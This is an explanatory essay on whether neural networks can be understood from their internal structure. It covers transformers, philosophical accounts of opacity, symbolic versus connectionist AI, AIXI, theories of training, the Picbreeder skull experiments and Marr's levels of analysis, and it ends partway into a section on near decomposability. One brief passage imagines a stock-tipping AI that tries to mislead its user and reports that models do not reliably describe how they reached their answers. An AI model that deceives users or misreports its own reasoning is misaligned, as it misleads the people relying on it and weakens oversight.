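# Whether neural networks can be understood from their internal structure

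## Trained networks and the senses in which they are opaque

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters or weights. Training on examples sets the parameters, which then stay fixed while the network is in use. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are networks with billions of parameters. Anyone with a copy of such a model can print out every parameter and every intermediate result of its calculations, but nobody can yet use that printout to explain more than fragments of how the model writes a poem or summarises a contract. Interpretability research aims to provide fuller explanations.

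### From a single neuron to a transformer

The smallest working part of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a neuron has two inputs, weights of 0.8 and −0.5, and a bias of −1, then inputs of 3 and 1 give an output of 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 0.9. If the second input rises to 4, the sum falls to −0.6, so the output is 0. Without the function's bend at zero, any stack of neurons would reduce to one large weighted sum.

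A layer is a set of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Layers between the network's input and its final output are called hidden layers, though anyone who runs the network can inspect them.

Training usually begins from random parameters. The training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and uses calculus to find how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, a method called gradient descent. Suppose the neuron above should have given 1.5 for the inputs 3 and 1 but gave 0.9, a squared error of 0.36. One small step changes the weights to 0.836 and −0.488 and the bias to −0.988, which raises the output to about 1.03. Training a language model repeats such steps over billions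 of parameters and an enormous amount of text, and nothing in the procedure favours parameters that a person could read.

Most large language models arrange their layers in a pattern known as the transformer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. At each position in the text the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

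$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer. The attention part, Attn, moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which computes a query, a key and a value at every position. These are short lists of numbers. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of the second position's value the head adds to the stream at the first. In "Anna dropped the cup because she", a head might carry information from "Anna" to "she" this way. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each position separately. It has a hidden layer of neurons like the one in the example, usually with many more neurons than there are numbers in the stream, followed by further weights that turn the neurons' outputs into an addition to the stream.

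Every part only adds to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the token's starting numbers plus everything that heads and MLP layers have added so far. A researcher can therefore split the final state into each part's contribution. But each part computes its contribution from a stream that already holds the earlier ones, so the contributions are not independent causes.

### Grown and not built

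AI systems are "grown more than they are built", as Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), borrowing the phrase from Chris Olah, his fellow co-founder of Anthropic. A programmer wrote the code that lets a delivery app's customers tip the driver, but nobody wrote a line of code that makes a language model prefer one word to another in a summary. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Engineers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and training produces the rest.

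Amodei calls this a fundamental difference from traditional software, which is perhaps a little strong, since people can also fail to fully understand programs they wrote themselves. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, by the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), discusses this problem in climate models, which accumulate "kludges", local fixes that make the program work for no principled reason, until its overall logic is hard to make out. But even a badly kludged climate model has named modules that someone designed for a purpose, such as modeling clouds. A trained network has no equivalent, so whoever studies it has to find the modules, if there are any, before naming them.

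### Activations, features and ways to change them

An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that the network computes for one particular input, whereas the parameters are the same for every input. The 0.9 above is an activation, and so is the whole residual stream at one position after the tenth layer. A list of two activations can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of several thousand is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space gives a fixed multiplier for each activation, and adding up the multiplied activations produces a single number, or reading. For the activations (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

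A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents and uses, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. One proposed reason is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Researchers therefore look for features mainly along directions rather than in single neurons. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define features as directions. Barez and colleagues allow for other geometric shapes, and they warn that a direction that controls a model's refusals need not be the only place where the model represents refusal. They also require that a candidate feature affect what the model does. Observation alone cannot establish this, because an activation may rise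 and fall with a property that the network never uses.

The test is an intervention in which researchers change an activation, let the network finish its computation, and observe the output. They rely on three basic kinds of intervention.

Ablation switches a component off. In March 2025, Time reported on research at Anthropic in which Claude rhymed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the internal feature for "rabbit" and ran the prompt again, the second line ended in "habit". When they suppressed a feature for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended in "jaguar".

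Patching replaces a component's activation with the value it had on another input. One might run a model on "The capital of France is", save the output of a single attention head, and paste it into a run on "The capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that head carries at least some of the information about the country.

Steering strengthens an activation or adds a direction to it. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and Amodei recalls that the model then brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

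### What is missing when nothing is hidden

A model can be opaque simply because a company keeps its parameters secret, or because a lay person cannot read its code even when the code is public. Creel sets these cases aside and asks what remains opaque to skilled people with full access.

Most later discussion starts from a definition in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing all of them impossible. Humphreys adds that the relevant elements depend on the kind of process. The sense in which a neural network is opaque depends almost entirely on which elements are relevant. If they are the individual multiplications and additions, each can be inspected,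 and the obstacle is their number. If they include what each part contributes to the result, a person cannot learn them just by reading the numbers.

Humphreys quotes an illustration from the physicist Steven Weinberg that fits the second case. A computer powerful enough to follow every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and its owner would still have to recognise temperature or turbulence in it. Physicists at least already had the concept of temperature, whereas nobody has a list of the right concepts for a language model in advance.

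Humphreys also attributed opacity partly to the speed of computation. Creel reasonably disagrees, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, and anyone can read the log afterwards. Length is a better explanation, since checking a long computation line by line could take more than a lifetime. But she argues that even a completed check would not show how the steps interact or how much each contributed to the result.

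Her own analysis distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person would come to know, and none of them guarantees another. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. Her example is a balloon-borne telescope in which cosmic rays flip bits, causing an error that studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal.

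A trained network does best on run transparency, because a researcher can record every activation that a prompt produces. Creel's notion also covers the training data, which researchers know less completely. When Google researchers generated pictures that an image classifier treated as dumbbells, the pictures included forearms and biceps. The researchers guessed that the training images had never shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

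Trained networks have some structural transparency. Anyone with the weights can trace each neuron's response through the layers, and Creel grants that in this sense, at least for smaller networks, one can know how the code instantiates the algorithm. But she also holds that a map of the components explains little when they are tiny, simple and numerous.

A trained network lacks functional transparency. Creel points out that machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it. Engineers wrote the learning algorithm, gradient descent, and can state it exactly. The trained parameters carry out the resulting algorithm, which nobody wrote and, for a large network, nobody can state. The original perceptron of 1958 is a single neuron that outputs one if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and zero otherwise. It is so simple that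 mathematicians have proved what it can and cannot learn, but Creel notes that such results rarely extend to the deep networks now in use.

The rule for a gradient step fits on one line, but it is much harder to explain why a few million such steps end at these parameters and not others. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates the opacity of this training process from the opacity of the resulting network's predictions, and argues that understanding the process would probably help explain the predictions too.

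Philosophers also disagree about where the opacity lies. Hajo Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that people use the word both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of the humans who deal with them. Humphreys defines opacity in the second sense, as relative to a person, so someone with better tools may face less of it. Ramón Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, replies that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from the limits of the person. An earlier paper by Alvarado and Humphreys, quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), raised the possibility that some representations in such systems match no familiar concept in language and are "permanently unknowable". If so, better tools would help only up to a point. Claus Beisbart (2021) defines a method as opaque to the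 extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. His definition suits the research best because it makes opacity a matter of degree, so a partial result can count as progress even if the network remains partly opaque.

### Explaining an output and explaining a network

Much work on explainable AI does not examine the inside of the network. LIME, a well-known explanation method, can be applied to a network that diagnoses patients from their records. It looks at how the diagnosis varies across records similar to one patient's and fits a weighted sum to the pattern. The doctor gets a short list of reasons for the diagnosis, such as sneezing, headache and no fatigue for flu. Creel counts this as a real if limited gain in functional transparency, since the list describes the network's behaviour around that one case and may expose an odd correlation. But the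 network computes neither the list nor the weighted sum. It weighs hundreds or thousands of small factors. Barez and colleagues report that different methods of scoring the importance of inputs can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some of these methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. Those methods can hardly describe what the parameters do.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka express the contrast as two questions, *why* the system gave an output and *how* it works internally. Research on the *how* is of two kinds. Mechanistic interpretability explains a behaviour by what each part of the network computes and how the parts are connected. Representational interpretability identifies what internal states represent, without tracing the computation that produces or uses them. Its standard tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property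 from the network's activations. For example, it is a representational finding that a probe can predict from the residual stream whether a text is in French. A mechanistic finding would identify which heads and neurons compute that property and which later ones use it.

Researchers in the field use the term "mechanistic" more loosely than this. Probing predates the term, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that many researchers now classify it as mechanistic. Barez and colleagues count a probe as mechanistic once someone has tested its direction by intervening on it. This is a fairly low standard. The Golden Gate experiment meets it, although researchers can turn a feature up without knowing how the model computes it or what the later layers do with it. The same survey acknowledges that changing a behaviour is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind it.

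All of this research assumes that a trained network has an organisation simpler than its full list of parameters, but that might be false. Humphreys, in a passage that Creel quotes, considered processes in which many things happen at once and "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If a language model is like that, the shortest true account of how it works is the model itself. Researchers can investigate this by examining one behaviour of one network at a time.

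Whether large networks contain a structure that people can find is a separate question from whether finding it would amount to understanding them. A team that named a million features in a model and charted every connection among them might still have more detail than anyone could understand. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a significant gap between the low-level mechanisms of neural networks and abstract descriptions of their behaviour. It asks whether rigorous science can still require explanation in the traditional sense, or whether the field needs standards that demand less interpretability.

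## The hope that engineered intelligence would have a simple form

Long before large neural networks existed, many researchers expected an artificial mind to be simple inside. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, thought they expected this because scientists and engineers are taught to look for "a simple, compact explanation" of everything, including intelligence. He wrote that newcomers to AI seemed to want a few basic mathematical laws. Winston was introducing *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), an essay by his colleague Marvin Minsky, who thought the search for one unified theory was holding the field back.

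### Symbols, neats and scruffies

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, stated a definite version of this hope in 1976. They defined a symbol as a physical pattern that can combine with others into larger expressions, as words combine into sentences. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds a collection of these expressions and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. Newell and Simon hypothesized that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action" (quoted in the course handout *Lecture 2 Quotes*).

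Newell and Simon's claim that a physical symbol system is "necessary" for general intelligence is a prediction about the internal structure of intelligent machines. Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* quotes their explanation that any system that shows general intelligence "will prove upon analysis to be a physical symbol system". Anyone who examines the inside of an intelligent machine should therefore find expressions and rules that act on them. If a program stores "Socrates is a man" and "every man is mortal", and a rule combines the two to produce "Socrates is mortal", a reader can point to each expression and follow the step. John McCarthy and other advocates of logic-based AI hoped to write down common sense in this way.

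In *Making a Mind Versus Modelling the Brain*, Dreyfus (1991) traced this hope to rationalist philosophy. On his account, symbolic AI looks for primitive elements and logical relations in the mind that mirror the primitive objects and relations of the world. Newell and Simon had turned this old rationalist view into an empirical claim. Their rivals wanted to model the brain instead, and psychologists later had the same dispute.

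A symbol system can be large. Starting in 1984, people on Douglas Lenat's Cyc project entered common-sense facts by hand, eventually millions of them. Each entry was readable, but the whole system was far more complicated than a few basic laws.

In the 1970s, Roger Schank coined the terms "neats" and "scruffies" for the two sides of the argument over neatness within AI. According to *neats vs. scruffies*, an entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' language, neats believed in logic and tended to build systems that reason the way people say they reason. Scruffies used whatever worked. Neats thought scruffy programs succeeded by accident and that people learned nothing about intelligence from them.

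Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) is a major work of the scruffy approach to AI. It describes a mind as a vast number of small processes, which Minsky called agents, none of them intelligent. An agent called Builder, which stacks a child's blocks, relies on other agents to find a block, get it and put it on top, and these rely on agents for seeing, grasping and moving. Minsky denied that any single principle lay behind the whole, but a mind of this kind could still be understood piece by piece, because anyone who examined Builder would find parts whose jobs have names.

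### Definitions that fit on one line

The purest version of the neat hope comes from mathematics. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff considered how to predict the next symbol of a sequence without knowing anything about its source. His method takes every program that could have produced the sequence so far, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and lets them vote:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},\qquad M(y\mid x)=\frac{M(xy)}{M(x)}$$

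Here $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the sum runs over programs whose output begins with $x$. Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101. One program of 20 bits prints 01 forever, and another of 30 bits prints 01 four times and then only ones. The shorter program has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer, so if these were the only two programs, the next bit would almost certainly be 0. Solomonoff later proved that if a computable process generates the sequence, the predictor's total expected squared error is finite, however long the sequence runs. For sequences of zeros and ones, the bound is about 0.35 times the length of the shortest program for that process.

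Marcus Hutter extended the scheme to action in 2000. His ideal agent, AIXI, weighs every program that could be its environment by the same rule and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=o_{1:m}r_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letters $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, $m$ is the last step the agent plans for, and $q$ ranges over possible environments. The alternating maxima and sums represent how the agent plans ahead. It picks its best action, averages over what might happen, picks again, and so on.

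No computer can evaluate either formula. The sums require knowing which of infinitely many programs will ever produce a given output, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this. Hutter's cut-down agent, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits running for at most $t$ steps, needs on the order of $t\cdot 2^{l}$ steps per action. When $l$ is 100, $2^{l}$ is about $10^{30}$.

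Shane Legg showed in 2006 that good practical predictors are not short in general, even though ideal prediction has a short definition. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence that at every step does the opposite of what it predicts. The program that generates this sequence is barely longer than the predictor itself, so every simple predictor fails completely on some simple sequence. A predictor that can eventually learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. The theorem concerns the worst case, and human language is not constructed to defeat language models, but the theorem does show that a simple definition of intelligence doesn't guarantee a simple intelligent machine.

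### From designed to intelligible

The hope rests on the argument that designed things have intelligible designs, so artificial intelligence, which people are designing, will have one too.

People who build a machine usually know what its parts are for, but they often don't understand the principles that make it work. Steam engines worked long before anyone understood the physics behind them, as the newsletter Hyperdimensional points out. Even then, an engineer could name the boiler, the piston and the condenser and say what each was for, because someone had to make each one.

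Designed things have readable parts because a designer chose each part to do a job, but the engineers of a network design only the procedure that trains it. Similarly, a breeder who selects dogs for herding knows the selection rule but may know nothing about the dog's nervous system. The argument that we can understand networks because we design them therefore establishes only that the *training procedure* has an intelligible design, which is much less than people hoped for.

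Trained networks could still have a simple form, as snowflakes and planetary orbits do without a designer. Hyperdimensional discusses recent claims by Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher who thinks that neurons looked jumbled because researchers expected a familiar, human design. In his view, the models are "already clean" to anyone who studies how they grew. The newsletter warns that he may well be wrong. But without the argument from design, this is the right kind of claim to make, because only looking inside the models can confirm it.

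### Four places to look for simplicity

Simplicity could lie in the definition of the goal, the learning rule, the learned content, or the statistical laws of training. People who disagree about whether AI is "simple" are often talking about different kinds of simplicity.

AIXI's simplicity lies in its goal, and so does much of a language model's. A language model's initial training minimises the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This formula is easy to learn, but someone who knows it will still know almost nothing about how a model writes a sonnet.

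Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that the compact description of a network is its learning rule together with its architecture. They pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Such a network is far easier to understand through the code that makes it than through the tuning of its neurons, and they conjectured that the same holds for brains. On this view, neuroscientists should study learning and development more than the adult brain's wiring.

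This is a good argument that the code is a short description of the network, but a weaker argument that the code is enough to understand it. The code leaves out the training data, which for a language model is enormous. It also barely changes when the same architecture is trained on records of chess games instead of French novels, so it cannot explain why one of the resulting networks plays chess.

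In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton gave up on the idea that learned content would be simple. He concluded that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, methods built on human knowledge of the subject had repeatedly lost to search and learning, general methods that exploit more computation. He called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and urged researchers to build in only the methods that can find such content. This advice leaves open what engineers could read in a system after it has learned, and the system might well discover space, objects or symmetry without anyone supplying them.

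Geoffrey Hinton gave a similar reason for pessimism in 2018. If there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, he said, people would have solved the problem ages ago. The opinion piece *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) uses his remark to argue against mechanistic interpretability as a whole, and suggests that the field attracts people with "neat" tastes. It may be right about the people, but Hinton's point only rules out simple rules stated in pixels. A network could still use fairly simple rules stated in terms of legs, wheels and outlines that it has first learned to detect.

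Statisticians had already argued over the value of simple models. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman described one culture that assumes a simple form for the process behind the data, such as a weighted sum plus noise, and draws conclusions from the fitted numbers. The other treats the process as unknown and looks for any function that predicts new cases well. He estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and he thought many of their conclusions were about their models rather than about nature.

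Breiman's best example is choosing five predictors out of thirty. There are about 140,000 ways to do it, and often many of the resulting equations fit within one per cent of the best. Each is simple and readable, but they differ on which variables matter. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. AI Frontiers cites him for the view that opaque systems beat neat formulas, but he also wanted to extract information from accurate black boxes, much as interpretability researchers do, and used his own random forests to rank the importance of medical variables.

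Ten years later the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the predictive culture at an MIT symposium. He complained that researchers who build statistical models of language count approximating unanalysed data as success, a standard he considered new in the history of science. He said one could film swarming bees and predict fairly well what the next swarm will do without learning anything about how bees communicate. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, borrowed Breiman's title for an essay in reply. He argued that language is a contingent and untidy product of history, so an accurate account of it may have to be a statistical model with very many parameters. Chomsky had also claimed that no statistical model could distinguish his famous sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse. Norvig cited a simple model by Fernando Pereira that rated the original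 about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed version.

Chomsky and Norvig disagreed about whether prediction can replace explanation. Interpretability offers a way to get from prediction to explanation. If a network predicts language well because it has learned something like a grammar, and researchers can recover that grammar from its weights, then the predictive model contains an explanation after all. If they recover only an enormous collection of special cases, the disagreement remains, because Norvig can say that this is what language is like while Chomsky can say that nobody has explained anything.

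### A mechanics of learning

The old hope looks strongest for the statistical laws of training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a position paper from April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that such a theory is emerging and propose calling it learning mechanics. The name reflects an analogy with motion, in which gradients push a network through the space of possible parameter settings as forces push a body. They want quantitative predictions of coarse quantities, eventually derived from first principles. They explicitly don't aim to describe everything, because a complete description would be as large as the thing it described and of little use.

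Part of their evidence comes from cases that mathematicians can solve. A deep network without the bend in each neuron's response computes only a weighted sum of its inputs, but its training is still nonlinear. With two layers of one weight each, the output is $w_2 w_1 x$, so the speed at which $w_1$ changes depends on $w_2$. For suitable starting weights, the equations that describe training have exact solutions, in which the network learns the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones later. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before complicated ones.

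Other evidence comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks. How such a network learns depends on how strongly the final layer's starting weights are scaled down as the network widens. In the "lazy" regime, training changes the output a great deal but hardly changes the internal activations, so the network learns no features for anyone to read. In the "rich" regime, the network learns features by reorganising its activations around structure in the data.

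Some measured regularities are very precise. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature $\lambda$, the loss is $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, and a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ turns $x$ into $(1-\eta\lambda)x$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In experiments that train typical networks on the whole dataset at each step, the steepest curvature climbs to about $2/\eta$ (200 for a learning rate of 0.01) and then hovers there. Theorists can now explain much of why it stays at that value, but much less of why it climbs.

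The best-known regularities are the scaling laws, by which a model's loss, a measure of its error on new text, falls as a power of its size, data and computation. Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the exponent for size was about 0.076, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by roughly 5 per cent. Later work changed the recommended balance between size and data but kept the power-law form. Nobody can yet calculate the exponents in advance across realistic settings.

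Simon and colleagues also point to practical results, such as a rule for choosing a learning rate on a narrow network and reusing it on a wide one. Finally, they report that networks with different architectures learn to represent things similarly, even when one is trained on images and another on text, though they add that this finding depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

Proponents of learning mechanics hope it will be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as its biology. Interpretability researchers often assume that features are directions, that each feature is located in a few components, that few features are active on any one input, and that complex computations are made of simpler ones. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold and when they fail. It could also explain how a mechanism forms, as evolution explains how an organ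 arose. Interpretability researchers would, in turn, give theorists well-described mechanisms to explain.

The proposal acknowledges that there is still no agreed mathematical definition of a feature and that most coarse statistics follow no known simple law. A theory of these statistics would also be too low-level to explain, on its own, what an activation means, just as the gas laws alone do not show a meteorologist where a storm is. Scaling laws, for example, put two models with the same size, data and loss at the same point on the curve, even if they work differently inside.

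### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can produce the same output and still be very different inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two that draw the same picture of a skull. The original came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images, and nobody had set out to make a skull. A small network drew each image by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning a colour. A visitor saw 15 images and picked the parents of the next generation, and an evolutionary algorithm altered their networks.

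The researchers rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The two networks' outputs look identical. Since every hidden neuron also produces one number per pixel, the researchers could display each neuron's activations as an image and see the whole network at once.

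In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the network needs only 24 distinct patterns. The trained copy is a patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output, after twelve layers. Changing a single weight in the bred network can make the skull wink or open its mouth, while changing one in the copy smears the image.

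In the orderly kind, which Kumar and colleagues call a *unified factored representation*, the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent ones apart. In a *fractured entangled representation*, several disconnected pieces do the same job, and each interferes with things it should leave alone. The copy's output is perfect. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can match in everything anyone observes but still differ under intervention. This is Breiman's Rashomon effect applied to a network's internal representations.

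The order of discovery may explain the difference. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th steps, long before there was a face, and everything later built on it. Gradient descent instead optimized directly for the finished image. But gradient descent may not be the cause. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley gave Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm the finished images as fixed targets, and it produced more bloated networks than the visitors had bred. The orderly network is also not simply the most compressed one, because the shortest program for a motionless skull doesn't need a separate control for winking.

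The copy's features might look orderly along directions other than single neurons. The researchers tried one alternative set of directions and also changed many weights at once in random combinations, and the copy still looked disordered. These results are decent evidence against this possibility, though they cannot exclude every way of redescribing the network.

A more serious limit is that the paper analyses only three images in depth. The copy was trained on one picture, so nothing in its training rewarded computing both halves of a face in the same way, whereas a language model's training data contains the same regularity in countless settings. The paper raises the question of what would happen with two skulls, or trillions. The comparison is also uneven, because the target picture was already the output of an orderly network, and visitors had picked its ancestors from a great many candidates.

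The evidence from large models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed in all three with chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as clear evidence that the model has separate mechanisms for the same operation. The result is suggestive, but behaviour alone cannot establish what mechanisms a model uses, and three trials of each problem are few. GPT-4 got both problems right, which, as they acknowledge, may mean either that it used one mechanism for both or that it still had separate mechanisms and the faulty one had been fixed.

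Later experiments show that the difference affects how much a network forgets when it is retrained. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) studied the function $|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, which two neurons can compute exactly. They retrained a hand-built network of this kind on positive inputs only, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back for 20 rounds, and then tested it on negative inputs. It forgot much less than networks that had learned the function from data, provided the slope changed in small stages. When the retraining target was a sawtooth, which ignores the symmetry, the hand-built network did worse than the others.

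The results for the skull image were similar. The bred network kept the rest of the face intact while it learned to open the mouth, but learning to add an X to one side of the image damaged every network. Adding spare neurons to the bred network made it forget more, apparently because training used them to build shortcuts outside the network's existing structure.

Gradient descent may be able to produce such order if training encourages it. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress the original network's activations and rewarded the original for being compressible. With this reward, networks that drew a butterfly developed visibly more regular internals. A small transformer learning division modulo 97 reached 99 per cent accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the training steps it needed with only the usual penalty on large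 weights.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley co-wrote all three papers, and the networks they examined are all far smaller than a commercial language model. The similarity between networks that Simon and colleagues report does not settle the matter for large models either, since two networks can share the same clutter. For the skull network, the researchers could display every neuron's response to every possible input as an image. As Sheppard and colleagues note, nobody can do that for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs.

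## What counts as understanding a network's structure

The two skull networks produce the same picture, but only one has a part that a researcher can identify as controlling the mouth. Understanding the structure behind a behaviour means knowing which parts of the network matter for it, what each part does, and how their connections produce the result. Someone with this understanding can also predict what the network will do on an untried input or after someone alters a part.

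A famous early chatbot is easy to understand in this way. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist. The program searched each sentence for keywords and ranked "father" above "everybody", so it answered "My father is afraid of everybody" with a question about the user's father. Anyone who knows the ranking can predict how the program would respond if a programmer reversed it.

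People can often predict a system's behavior from its record without knowing how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a model that people trust on this basis to an oracle. The longer version of their paper gives the example of an AI that recommends a stock. If its earlier tips made money, the user has some reason to buy. But that reason has nothing to do with the company's business, and it is weak if the AI is trying to mislead.

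The Golden Gate Bridge experiment showed that controlling a model doesn't require understanding its structure either. Researchers also can't learn how a model works just by asking it. A language model can recite the schoolbook method for adding 27 and 15 because that method is common in its training text, whether or not it computed the sum that way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite several experiments in which models did not reliably describe how they reached their answers.

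### Identical conversation, different insides

Block's best-known argument concerns an imaginary machine that converses as well as a person. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and types the next line. After each further remark, it finds one that begins with the whole exchange so far and again types the next line. The machine can give a sensible answer to anything the judge might type without working anything out.

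Block concluded that two systems could match in everything they do and would do, while only one of them was intelligent. He did not think that intelligence requires one particular internal structure. If Martians behaved like us but made inferences by a different method, he wrote, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributed this to the nature of its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. This disagreement hardly matters for interpretability, because a machine that looks up its answers has a different structure from one that works them out, even if both could produce the same good conversation.

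Nobody could build the lookup table, because even if the judge could choose from only 10,000 remarks each time, ten remarks would require $10^{40}$ stored conversations. A model with a trillion parameters has only $10^{12}$ numbers in which to store information. A language model therefore has to reuse the same mechanisms across a vast number of conversations. This rules out a pure lookup table, but those mechanisms could still be anything from a tidy grammar to a collection of overlapping tricks.

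### Three levels of a cash register

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that completely understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. He used a supermarket cash register as his example.

The top level is the computational theory, which covers what the device computes and why. Marr explains that a cash register adds, rather than multiplies, because its totals should meet several conditions that together define addition. A customer who buys nothing should pay nothing. The total should be the same whatever order the goods are in, and whether the customer pays for them together or in two piles. Returning an item should cancel its price.

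The middle level consists of a way of representing the numbers and an algorithm that works on them. To add 27 and 15 in decimal notation, a register can add 7 and 5, write 2 and carry 1, then add 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4, which makes the total 42. A binary register would add 11011 and 1111 with a different series of carries and get 101010, which is also 42. The bottom level is the physical implementation. A child with a pencil can follow the same decimal algorithm as a register made of transistors.

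Marr thought these levels were only loosely connected, so knowing one leaves much open about the others. The total on the receipt does not show whether the register works in decimal or binary, but a fault might. If the carrying mechanism broke, the decimal register would print 32 for this sum and the binary one would print 20. Marr remarked that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways, and evidence about human perception convinced him that the brain does not use the first stereo vision algorithm he and Tomaso Poggio had proposed. Behaviour can therefore help identify a structure, particularly when researchers study errors as well as successes.

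Researchers know a neural network's bottom level almost perfectly, but they mostly lack knowledge of the middle level. Creel calls this knowledge functional transparency. The top level is also harder for them than it was for Marr, who could start from the known purpose of a cash register. A researcher who studies an attention head must discover what it computes as well as how.

### Parts that can be studied apart

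Explaining a system in terms of its parts assumes that the parts can be studied separately. This works when the interactions within parts are much stronger than the interactions between them, a condition that Herbert Simon described in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) and called near decomposability.

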